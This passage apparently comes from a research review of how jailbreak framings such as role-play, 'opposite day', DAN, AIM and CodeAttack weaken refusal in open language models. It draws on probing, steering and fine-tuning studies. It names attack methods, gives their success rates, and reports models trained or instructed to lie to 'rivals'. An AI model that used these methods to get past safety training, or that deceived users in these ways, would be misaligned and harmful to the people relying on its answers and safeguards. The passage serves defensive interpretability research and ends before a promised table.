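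The pattern extends beyond these prompts and small models. When an automated method wrote role-plays for individual requests, they succeeded on 46% to 62% of the requests, and the successful ones scored about 0.9 at the request and less than 0.1 at the start of the answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the red-team role-play raised harmful replies from 2.5% to 34.2%, and the requests where it worked scored 0.74 and 0.07 at the same two points. The 70B model still refused 64.8% of requests in that role-play, compared with 8.5% for the 8B version.

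However, some jailbreaks do impair the recognition of harm. Chua and colleagues found that, before the model generates any token, some jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness direction and others suppress the refusal direction. They also found that different classes of attack can be distinguished by their effects on these two directions.

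## Third view: the framing supplies a reversal rule that the model applies

The first two views don't explain how opposite day reverses a model's answers. A third view is that the model learns the task "give the opposite" from its context and carries it out as it would "translate this into French", without any change of character.

To follow a reversal rule reliably, saying "yes" whenever the truth is "no", a model has to work out the truth, so the true answer should still be somewhere in its internal states during the game. The rule should also be a separate piece of information, which researchers might be able to take out of one prompt and insert into another. Success at the game should depend mostly on how well a model picks up rules from context, and much less on how scrupulous its training has made it.

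### Learning to reverse labels

The older evidence concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels, such as enthusiastic film reviews marked "negative", then asked for the labels of new items. Across six tasks with two labels each, flipping every example lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its usual answers would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the new rule on most items. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance, and the smallest models' accuracy barely changed.

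Instruction tuning, an early form of post-training, made reversal harder. With every label flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31%, but that of its instruction-tuned versions never dropped clearly below chance. The tuned versions were better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so their difficulty was specific to labels that contradicted what the words mean.

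Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found similar resistance in newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight reversed examples, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 90.4% to 47.4%, so it followed the reversal rule about half the time. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't reverse labels from examples, which seems too strong. One reversed example lowered accuracy on such reviews by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, but the experiment didn't test more than eight. In the work by Bigelow and colleagues, relabelled sentiment followed much the same S-shaped curve as a personality did, and eight examples may be too few to reach the part of the curve where the model mostly follows the reversed labels.

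### A vector for "opposite"

If a model follows a rule, some internal state must carry it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated such states for more than 40 simple tasks, including giving a word's antonym. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lists of word pairs and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the pairs so that the list no longer showed any rule, and put back one head's recorded output at a time to see which heads made the right answer likely again. They kept the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks. The function vector for a task *t* is the sum of those heads' average outputs on prompts for that task:

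*v*(*t*) = Σ (average output of head *j* on prompts for *t*)

Adding the antonym vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J made the model produce opposites in sentences that contained no examples. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J gave the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Even when the text called for a synonym, GPT-J with the vector gave the antonym 52.7% of the time.

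Such a function vector must trigger some computation in later layers that finds the opposite of the particular word, because adding a fixed vector can't by itself turn each word into its opposite. If adding *a* turned "hot" into "cold" and adding it again turned "cold" back into "hot", then 2*a* would be 0, and so would *a*. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lost most of their effect when added late in the model, which is consistent with later layers doing this computation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), which chooses the heads by a different method, also obtains antonym vectors, in GPT-J and in the newer Gemma 2 2B.

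This is good evidence that a model can hold a reversal rule separately from any character. But the opposite of "hot" is always "cold", while the reply to an opposite-day question depends on the facts. A vector that makes a model produce antonyms therefore might not make it reverse its factual claims about planets.

An opposite day game also presents its rule in two ways, as an instruction and through worked examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt for the same tasks and compared the 20 most important attention heads for each. The two sets shared only 4 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The larger model has about a thousand heads, so chance alone would give less than one shared head. The overlap is therefore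 real, but most of the heads differed, so a model may not represent even a plain reversal rule in a single place.

The model may also not represent the rule all the time. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that models build a transferable representation of a task when they need it, rather than smoothly refining one lasting representation. A measurement taken between two opposite-day questions could therefore miss a rule that the model still applies.

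### Wrong answers on request

Most users state a rule rather than demonstrate it with dozens of examples. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey instructions that contradict their training habits, such as writing code without comments or deliberately answering questions incorrectly. The second kind resembles opposite day, except that any wrong answer is accepted. The benchmark has 93 questions of this kind in each of two languages, and another model graded the replies. The table gives scores out of 100 for a few of the models, all from 2025.

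| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 58.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, non-reasoning version | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, non-reasoning version | 14.3 | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, which also reasons | 32.6 | 13.6 |

The Qwen models did far better when they wrote out their reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this lets a model interpret an odd instruction, then draft and check a reply. That is consistent with the model applying a reversal rule, since it can first state the right answer and then change it. However, reasoning is evidently not enough for gpt-oss-120b, and the large gaps between languages are a reason not to rely on any single score.

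Any of these models could presumably generate a wrong answer, so a low score more likely means that the habit of answering correctly prevailed, as the usual meaning of "positive" did in the tuned PaLM models. If so, a reversal rule competes with what training has reinforced, and a model that doesn't follow the rule may still understand it.

### Opposite day inside Gemma 3

The most direct test of this view is a study by Lampinen and colleagues, who examined the internal states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, before and during the game. They had a language model write yes/no questions about basic science and the model's own identity, then rewrite each question so that the opposite answer became true. This made "yes" right as often as "no", so a probe can't score well just by telling the two words apart.

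They fitted a logistic-regression probe on 90% of these questions with no framing before them, reading the state on the appended "Yes" or "No", and kept the other 10% for testing. To summarise how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones, they defined a margin. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, then

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, right answer) − φ(*q*, wrong answer)]

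with the sum taken over all the questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two questions. Before the game, the right answers score 3 and 2 and the wrong ones −2 and −1, so the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. During the game the right answers score −1 and 0.5 and the wrong ones 2 and 1.5. The margin is now −3 − 1 = −4, and the negative sign means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the margin unchanged, so a general drift of the conversation towards "factual" or "non-factual" can't produce the flip.

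In the real experiment, the probe separated the two kinds of answer cleanly without any framing. Much of that separation disappeared after the user announced opposite day and the model jokingly accepted. After the two worked examples, the margin was negative. A second probe, fitted in the same way on yes/no questions about ethics, behaved similarly, and its margin also changed sign.

Gemma's answers reversed too. Its accuracy on the general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, where a perfect reversal would have left 1%. The Evil Confidant persona did not produce this reversal in GPT-3.5. Gemma's reversal was less complete on questions with less settled answers. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 26.7% on questions about the model's identity, and from 86.4% to 45.5% on questions about whether it is conscious, which is close to guessing.

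Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 14B, and both margins flipped there too. The results were noisier, probably because this model was less reliable to begin with. Without any framing, it answered only 75 to 86% of the factual and identity questions correctly.

### Truth and the expected answer

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a probe fitted only on ordinary conversation may have found a direction for the answer the context calls for, rather than for truth. Post-training rewards correct answers, so in ordinary conversation the true answer is also the one the model ought to give. On opposite day the answer called for changes, so the probe's result could change too, even if Gemma has not come to represent false things as true.

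*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to show why such a probe must be ambiguous. The system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report that value to an ally and the other value to a rival. For allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those examples could track either one. For rivals they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer will look like a truth detector whose output has flipped.

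Jayabahu scored each probe by how often it ranks a random trial with the value 1 above a random trial with the value 0. On this scale 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect inversion. When a system prompt told Gemma 2 9B to deceive rivals, the model did so 79.7% of the time. A probe fitted on ally trials alone scored 0.015 on the rival trials, but one fitted on both kinds scored 1.000. In a version of Gemma that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival, the corresponding scores were 0.006 and 1.000.

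So the truth was still readable while the model gave the opposite answer, as the reversal-rule view predicts. The better probe could not have worked out the truth from the required answer and the asker's identity, because no weighted sum of the two can express how they determine it. The truth is the same as the required answer when the asker is an ally and the opposite when the asker is a rival.

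The probe may have been reading a leftover copy of the secret value, since the prompt states it. When the model instead had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, the probe did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later. This is evidence against simple copying, although the models lied less consistently in that version. Adding the direction to the trained liar's internal states made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is also little sign that the model used it.

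Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They fitted another factuality probe on the general questions, some without a framing and some after the opposite-day prompt, and always labelled the true answer as true, so the probe's direction had to track the truth even when the expected answer flipped. They kept this probe fixed throughout each later conversation, which avoids another problem that Jayabahu found. In one condition, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080, while one carried over from a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials.

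### What role-play did to the sturdier probe

The first long conversation was a published exchange in which a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the second, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras, the body's supposed energy centres, and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both with one side presented as Gemma's own replies.

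By the end, the margin for questions on the conversation's topic had turned negative, while the margin for general questions held up fairly well. The answers followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, but it still answered 95.0% of the general questions correctly. A rule to give the opposite answer would have reversed both sets, whereas someone who believes in chakras would still have ordinary views on unrelated questions, such as whether sound can cross a vacuum.

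The flip also suggests that opposite day and these role-plays change the model in different ways. The researchers had fitted the probe so that opposite day would not reverse it, but role-play still did. They used only one opposite-day prompt to fit it, though, so other reversal games might still reverse it.

Several variations suggest that the model is taking on a role. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, one for and one against, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, and the margin moved much of the way back but didn't become positive. The replayed script produced much the same shift as a conversation that Gemma really had with a user about consciousness, so the model doesn't need to have chosen the words itself.

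Model size also mattered. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. This fits the idea that the shift depends on using context well, but a model needs that ability as much to play a role as to apply a rule.

Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model along a direction in its state just before the answer. Without a prior conversation, this pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push moved its answers on chakras towards "no", but the effect on the consciousness questions was much the same with and without the conversation. Because a direction's effect can reverse between framings, anyone who finds a direction in one framing and cancels it in another needs to check which way it pushes there.

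### Stories and the stability of truth probes

Explicit fiction had far less effect. In conversations where a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one, a story about a civilisation inside the sun left the factuality margin almost unchanged. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversation on the same theme. Telling a story about a strange world, which is all that many invented-world jailbreaks ask for, is evidently different from speaking as someone who believes in it.

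How fiction affects a truth probe may depend on how familiar the fiction is. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 16 open models to separate true statements from all others. They then changed which statements counted as true and measured how far the probe's boundary moved. Counting claims from well-known fiction as true moved it only a little. It moved most when they counted factual-sounding claims about made-up things, which were presumably absent from the models' training data. They attribute the difference to familiarity, and a later version of the paper is titled *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025).

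Claims about a planet that a user has just made up belong with the unfamiliar claims, so probe readings on them deserve less trust than readings on claims about a famous novel. The comparison is indirect, because Dies and colleagues relabelled the probe's training data and did not tell the models that the fiction was true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that probes with only two labels often confidently label statements that are neither true nor false as one or the other, so a clear "false" for a claim about an imaginary planet may mean very little.

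### Playing Darwin without believing it

Other work found that role-play barely changes truth-probe scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and types, then applied a truth probe to its internal states on statements that are now known to be false but that the character would have accepted. For Darwin, one was that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. With a system prompt describing the character, the model answered in character in every test of its identity. The probe scored the character's false beliefs as slightly more true than other falsehoods on the same topics, but still classified them as false.

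Sturgeon and colleagues read the model's state at the end of a statement that the character had not asserted, because it was in the user's message, whereas the opposite-day probes read the model's own answer. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when the statement is in the model's turn. The subject may matter more, because Darwin's physics contradicts settled science, while a model's own consciousness is open to argument. A system prompt also only describes a character, but the replayed conversations already contained many replies in character.

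They also ran a behavioural test. They fine-tuned the model to play each character, wrote one of the character's false beliefs into the model's side of the conversation, and then challenged it. The model stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time, and often retracted it while still speaking as the character. A model can apparently play a character while keeping its knowledge of the facts. This looks rather like applying a rule to the output, which brings this view closer to the view that the framing makes the model play another character.

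### Instructions to lie

A prompt can also order the model to answer wrongly without presenting the task as a game. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements true or false under a truthful, neutral or deceptive prompt. The deceptive prompt calls the model a dishonest assistant and tells it to assess the statement incorrectly, so it combines a character with a reversal rule.

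The models differed greatly in how far they obeyed the deceptive prompt. On simple affirmative statements, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 97.3% to 10.3% and Gemma 2 9B's from 98.1% to 15.9%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama still got 60.2% right, and Mistral 7B got 92.2%. The larger Llama's result doesn't fit a simple pattern of bigger models being better at reversal. Perhaps it resisted the order to be dishonest and would have played an opposite-day game more readily, but the study didn't include an opposite-day prompt.

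The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare the average internal states of the two models that obeyed best. The truthful and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features throughout. The deceptive prompt produced very different ones, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama's 32 and around layer 21 in Gemma. Linear probes that predicted whether the model would say "True" or "False" were also most accurate at about these depths.

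A few features behaved almost like switches. In Llama, one of the two features most sensitive to the prompt at layer 16 was active almost only under truthful instructions. At layer 32 the pattern was reversed, with strong activity under deceptive instructions. Long and colleagues propose that middle layers suppress a cue for truth and late layers strengthen the deceptive output. But each layer has its own dictionary of features, so this is not one feature changing sign. And a feature that responds to the prompt as a whole might respond to the word "dishonest" without helping to reverse an answer.

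They also argue that the factual information survives, because probes could predict the model's answer under all three prompts. That doesn't quite follow, because when a model obeys perfectly, its answer is always the reverse of the truth, and a probe fitted only on such cases could be detecting either one. Jayabahu's ally trials have the same ambiguity.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates truth from expectation more carefully. Its prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so only false statements follow the instruction. Probes fitted on any one of five ordinary kinds of truth worked on the other four but did poorly with this prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that even an instruction with no reversal, such as asking whether a statement is correct, changes the geometry of truth probes.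 A shift in a truth direction during a reversal game is therefore weak evidence of reversal unless a neutral instruction fails to produce the same shift.

### A rule or a role

Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as the explanation for their results. They cite the argument in which the margin changed with the speaker, the weak effect of stories, and the replayed scripts, which changed Gemma's states even though Gemma had not written them. In their reading, the representations change to fit the role the model is playing, and its underlying knowledge need not change.

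However, most of that evidence comes from the longer conversations. In the opposite day game, the model reversed its answers about everything from the size of the sun to its own identity, and it is hard to name a character whose only consistent trait is being wrong about all of these. A reversal rule describes that behaviour more simply. If "someone playing opposite day" counts as a role, then every instruction creates a role, and the role view no longer leads to different predictions from the rule view.

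Measuring Gemma's position on the Assistant Axis during opposite day would help decide between the two explanations. If the game only supplies a rule, that position should barely move, and capping any drift should not bring the true answers back. Lampinen and colleagues measured factuality and ethics but not the Assistant persona, so their results don't settle the question.

They also didn't test harmful requests, for which "the opposite" has no single meaning. The ethics questions are the closest to what people use jailbreaks to get, but a model that says on opposite day that stealing is acceptable might still refuse to explain how to rob a house.

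## Fourth view: different framings work by different routes

Each view so far draws its best evidence from a different kind of prompt. Villainous characters move a model away from the Assistant, professional role-plays weaken refusal while the model still represents the harm, and opposite day looks most like a rule. The framings may not share one explanation. The prompts read alike because each reverses something, but they could produce compliance through unrelated internal changes.

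One way to test this is to check whether a detector or a correction built from one framing, such as an evil twin, also works on another, such as an inverted planet. Both should carry over if the framings act on the same thing inside a model, and neither should if they work by separate routes. Researchers have run both kinds of test on large collections of jailbreaks, and the results seem to conflict. Detectors mostly fail on attacks they weren't built from, while corrections work on nearly all attacks.

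Both results are easy to over-interpret. A detector can fail on a new framing because it learned the wording of the old ones, and a correction can work on a new framing because it makes the model refuse regardless of why it was complying.

### Predicting success on unseen attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied five open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to each of 300 harmful requests, which made 10,800 prompts including the plain requests. They then trained probes to predict, from the model's state at the last token of the prompt, whether the attack would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can use patterns that don't lie along a single direction.

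To test transfer, the researchers left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probe on that method alone. The table shows the average accuracy on these omitted methods, next to the accuracy on new prompts from methods in the training data. The nonlinear figures are for the simpler of the two kinds of network.

| Model | Linear, familiar methods | Linear, unseen method | Nonlinear, familiar methods | Nonlinear, unseen method |
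|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% | 75% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% | 86% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 41% | 81% | 51% |

The exception is Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. On the other four models, the probes averaged between 41% and 64% on unseen methods. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that a universal feature may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

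A misplaced cut-off could explain some of the probes' failures. The researchers trained the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, but the success rate of a left-out method could be far from 50%. On Gemma, the best method succeeded about 35% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right on roughly 65% or more of the prompts for any method. The linear probe was right on 47%, so it was evidently predicting success far too often. This could happen if the new method's wording pushed every state past the cut-off, even if the probe still ranked successful prompts above unsuccessful ones. Accuracy can't distinguish a misplaced cut-off from a useless direction, but a ranking score like the one Jayabahu used could.

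Success also depends on the model's ability to comply, not just its willingness. The judge counted a reply as a success only if it carried out the request, so an attack that encodes the request can fail because the model can't decode it. Training a probe mostly on other attacks would have done little to make it sensitive to this kind of failure.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' states. Without intervention, the models complied with 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing the states towards what the nonlinear probe classed as a failed jailbreak reduced compliance to 4.8%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 41.0%. With the linear probe, the figures were 15.2% and 27.8%. The features the probes found therefore affect behaviour. But these probes were trained on all the methods together, and the requests had no framing, so the experiment can't show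 whether different methods act on different features.

The collection included AIM, Evil Confidant and a developer-mode prompt. The averages combine results for these prompts with results for very different methods, such as a required opening phrase and a Wikipedia format, so they don't show whether a detector trained on one evil character would detect another.

### Three attacks with three internal patterns

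Chua and colleagues provide more specific evidence for separate routes. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the harmfulness and refusal directions on successful prompts from three attacks. DAN supplies a persona, PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request until the target complies, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The table summarises their results at a late layer, before and during the answer.

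| Prompt | Harmfulness, before the answer | Refusal, before the answer | Both, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

Qwen2.5 7B showed similar patterns. Under DAN, the models recognised harm but did not refuse, as the second view predicts. They seem not to have recognised any harm under CodeAttack.

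PAIR is puzzling because the model complied despite a high reading on the refusal direction. A high reading may not be enough to produce a refusal, or the direction may also respond to something else in the rewritten prompts. The low harmfulness reading is ambiguous too, because rewriting changes the request itself. The new version may really sound less harmful, in which case the low reading could be accurate.

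The three patterns also depend on which layer the researchers measured. Around layer 12 of 32, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned, so an attack that lowers one reading tends to lower the other. The directions separate only in later layers, and the measurements in the table come from layer 27.

The late return of the signals suggests that a successful jailbreak doesn't hide the harm for long. Once the model was writing the answer, DAN and PAIR looked the same as plain harmful requests. Chua and colleagues think that by then the prompt has already committed the model to complying. The size of the return is harder to judge, because they measured the signal for each kind of prompt at the token where it peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find.

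This comparison shows that a persona, a rewritten request and a block of code affect a model differently, which is not very surprising given how little they have in common. But DAN is the only persona, and there is no reversal game or invented world, so two framings that both reverse norms might still leave the same pattern.

### Training the two directions to act together

Chua and colleagues then asked whether one correction could deal with all three patterns. They fine-tuned the models so that harmful requests would activate both directions. Let *p*(harm) be the cosine between the state at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and *p*(refusal) the cosine between the state at an answer-start token and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

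max(0, *m* − *p*(harm)) + max(0, *m* − *p*(refusal))

where *m* is a target that both cosines should reach. Suppose that *m* is 0.5 and a request resembling DAN's pattern gives 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal. The penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training pushes the refusal reading up. With the readings swapped, as in PAIR, it would push the harmfulness reading up instead. For harmless requests, the penalty discourages positive readings on either direction. A similar penalty applies during the answer, and the model also practises writing refusals.

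Each term in this formula raises its own reading separately, so the formula doesn't make one reading depend on the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect and builds up over many training steps.

The table gives the success rates of four attacks before and after training. PAP rewrites requests as persuasive appeals, and DeepInception nests fictional scenes inside one another.

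| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| PAP | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |

One correction nearly eliminated the persuasive and fictional attacks, greatly reduced PAIR, and barely affected CodeAttack. According to the researchers, this is because training can strengthen a signal only if some of it is already there, and CodeAttack leaves almost none on either direction. Inside the trained models, the representations of DAN and PAIR prompts moved close to those of plain harmful requests, while those of CodeAttack prompts stayed near the harmless ones. CodeAttack was less resistant to the correction in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where its success rate fell from 68.8% to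 24.2%.

The coupling may account for less of the shared benefit than it seems to. Ordinary training on the same data, using only examples of refusals, already reduced PAIR's success rate on the smaller Llama to 4.7%. But that model also refused 23.9% of harmless prompts designed to sound dangerous, compared with 3.5% after the coupled training. The coupling seems to have helped mainly by keeping the refusals selective. It also didn't stop CodeAttack, whose success rate rose to 45.5% after the ordinary training.

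### Corrections that transfer

The main evidence against separate routes comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, in which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 attack types on four open chat models. For each type that worked, they built a difference-of-means vector by subtracting the model's average state at the end of many harmful requests without the attack from its average state with the attack. If two attacks work in the same way, subtracting the vector for one should stop the other. To test this, they took 20 successful prompts of each type, subtracted each vector in turn at every token, and checked how many prompts still worked.

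The attacks' average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 13.9%, depending on the model and the vector. Random vectors of the same length lowered it only to between 56.5% and 71.4%. Even vectors from gibberish suffixes stopped attacks written in ordinary English. In their 2026 version of the paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery added three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak. Only two or three attacks worked often enough to test on these models, and none involved an evil character. Their vectors mostly transferred too.

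Three of the types that worked concern norms. Only Evil Confidant inverts them, by telling the character to do harm instead of helping. AIM is amoral, and the developer-mode prompt asks for an additional reply that ignores the rules. None is a reversal game or a world with reversed ethics. Ball and colleagues give results for every pair of types, so we can separate these three from the rest. The table averages the results for Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen1.5 14B.

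| Vector subtracted | Evil Confidant, AIM and developer-mode prompts that still worked |
|---|---|
| From another of the three | 0.3% |
| From a rule against punctuation and long words | 0.0% |
| From gibberish suffixes | 0.0% |
| From a Wikipedia format | 13.3% |
| From translation into Italian | 13.9% |
| Random | 57.2% |

The vectors for the three persona prompts transfer to one another almost perfectly, with only one success left in 360 trials. But a vector from a prompt that forbids punctuation and long words works just as well, even though that prompt includes no persona and reverses nothing. The inversion of norms therefore can't be what these vectors have in common.

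The Italian vector raises a more serious doubt. Translating a harmful request into Italian is a poor jailbreak. It worked on less than 1% of requests to Qwen and at most 12.2% on the Vicuna models. If the vectors stop attacks because they capture how jailbreaks work, a vector from a jailbreak that rarely works should do little. Yet across all the attack types tested on Qwen, subtracting it left only about 4% of the successful prompts working, compared with 61.3% for a random vector. On the Vicuna models, it left about 36% and 15%. It was less effective than most of the other vectors but far more effective than a random one. Perhaps anything that makes a request look less like a plain English request for harm moves the model's state in a similar direction, and subtracting that movement restores the refusal.

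The correction may also stop attacks by damaging the model in general. Ball and colleagues found that subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered Qwen's score on a general-knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, and Qwen was the model on which the correction stopped nearly every attack. But the Vicuna models lost no more than 2.8 points, so general damage can't explain the transfer there. A better check would be to apply the same subtraction to harmless requests and count the refusals, as in the role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues.

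### How detectors can fail while corrections work

An invented example shows how the results on detectors and corrections could both be right. Suppose three numbers describe a model's state: its readiness to refuse, the presence of a villain, and the presence of odd formatting. An evil persona changes the state by (−4, 4, 0) and a formatting rule by (−4, 0, 4). The cosine between these changes is 16/32 = 0.5.

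A detector trained to recognize the villain persona will miss the formatting rule. But subtracting the persona's change from a request with the formatting rule gives (−4, 0, 4) − (−4, 4, 0) = (0, −4, 4), which returns the first number, readiness to refuse, to normal. The correction works because both attacks lower readiness to refuse, though in different ways, and the subtraction reverses that drop.

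Real jailbreak vectors are about as similar as those in the example, with an average pairwise cosine between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. In the example, removing the shared first number leaves (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), which have a cosine of 0. But when Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the real vectors, the similarity fell only slightly. Real attacks must therefore share more than their effect on that direction, though the extra part could simply be the presence of extra instructions.

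Removing the harmfulness direction made the vectors much worse at stopping attacks. On Vicuna 13B, the attack success rate after correction rose from 2.3% to 48.0%, compared with 66.2% for a random vector. On Llama 2 13B, it rose from 0% to 58.3%, compared with 80.3% for a random vector. In these two models, most of the transfer depends on the harmfulness direction. On MPT 7B, the rate rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, so the attacks on that model must share some other component that affects compliance.

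Ball and colleagues interpret this as evidence that jailbreaks make a model see the request as less harmful. This appears to contradict the finding by Chua and colleagues that DAN leaves the harmfulness reading high, but the disagreement may only be about what to call the direction Ball and colleagues measured. They measured it at the end-of-instruction tag, a template token after the request, and confirmed it by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues found that states close to that position reflect whether the model will refuse, so the direction is probably at least partly a refusal direction. Ball's and Chua's groups would then agree that persona prompts lower it.

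Ball and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all the prompt's tokens. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT. They also found no clear relation between how far an attack lowered the reading and how often the attack worked. For example, Evil Confidant lowered the reading relatively little on Qwen but succeeded on 96% of requests.

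Their data also show some sign of separate routes. In the 2024 version, the changes that each attack type produced formed distinct clusters, even though one vector can stop nearly all of the attacks. In the Vicuna models, AIM lay close to another attack with a persona-like voice, and two attacks that bury the request among creative-writing tasks lay close to each other.

### Transfer between models

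"Transfer" can also mean that a jailbreak works on more than one model, and evidence about one kind of transfer doesn't settle the other. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 attack strategies on 313 harmful requests in 20 open models, collecting ten replies to each prompt. They also measured how similar each pair of models was by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal states.

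When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one reliably predicted its success on the other. Angell and colleagues also made attacks transfer better by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit something in the way models represent text, not just gaps in their safety training.

Jailbreaks that work on more than one model may still exploit different weaknesses. An evil twin prompt and a CodeAttack prompt might both transfer to a second model because each exploits a different weakness that the two models share.

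Refusal itself seems to be similar even across models with quite different designs. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared transformers with Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. They found a rotation that lines up Llama 3.1's internal states with Falcon-Mamba's, used it to carry over Llama's refusal direction, and removed that direction from Falcon-Mamba. Harmful replies to plain requests rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, about as much as when they removed Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. Removing a random direction gave a rate of 9.0%.

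### Whether persona change and refusal loss are one change

The Falcon-Mamba experiments also bear on whether a persona prompt weakens refusal by changing the model's character or does the two separately. The model may lose its refusals because it stops being the Assistant, in which case the first two views describe the same event. Or the prompt may introduce a character and also weaken refusal independently.

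Bosco and Srinivasan first tried the same correction on three attacks. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, they strengthened the refusal direction throughout the answer. Attack success rates fell from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that dictate the opening words of the reply, from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framings, and only from 81.5% to 30.0% for a DAN-style persona prompt.

With the correction, 169 of 200 replies to the persona prompt opened with the kind of disclaimer that normally begins a refusal, compared with 13 without it. But in 28 of the 169, the model explicitly reversed itself after the disclaimer and began to comply. The correction sometimes produced only the start of a refusal because the prompt still described a character who would answer. Strengthening refusal further made the text degenerate.

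The researchers therefore looked for a persona direction, defined as the change the persona prompt makes to the model's state on a harmful request. In Falcon-Mamba, its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.30. A step of length 1 along the persona direction lowers the refusal reading by 0.30 and moves the state √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95, at right angles to refusal. Adopting the persona includes some loss of refusal, but most of the change is in other directions.

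They then tried correcting each direction separately and both together. They ran a similar test on Mistral 7B, a transformer, with a stronger persona prompt modelled on AIM. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

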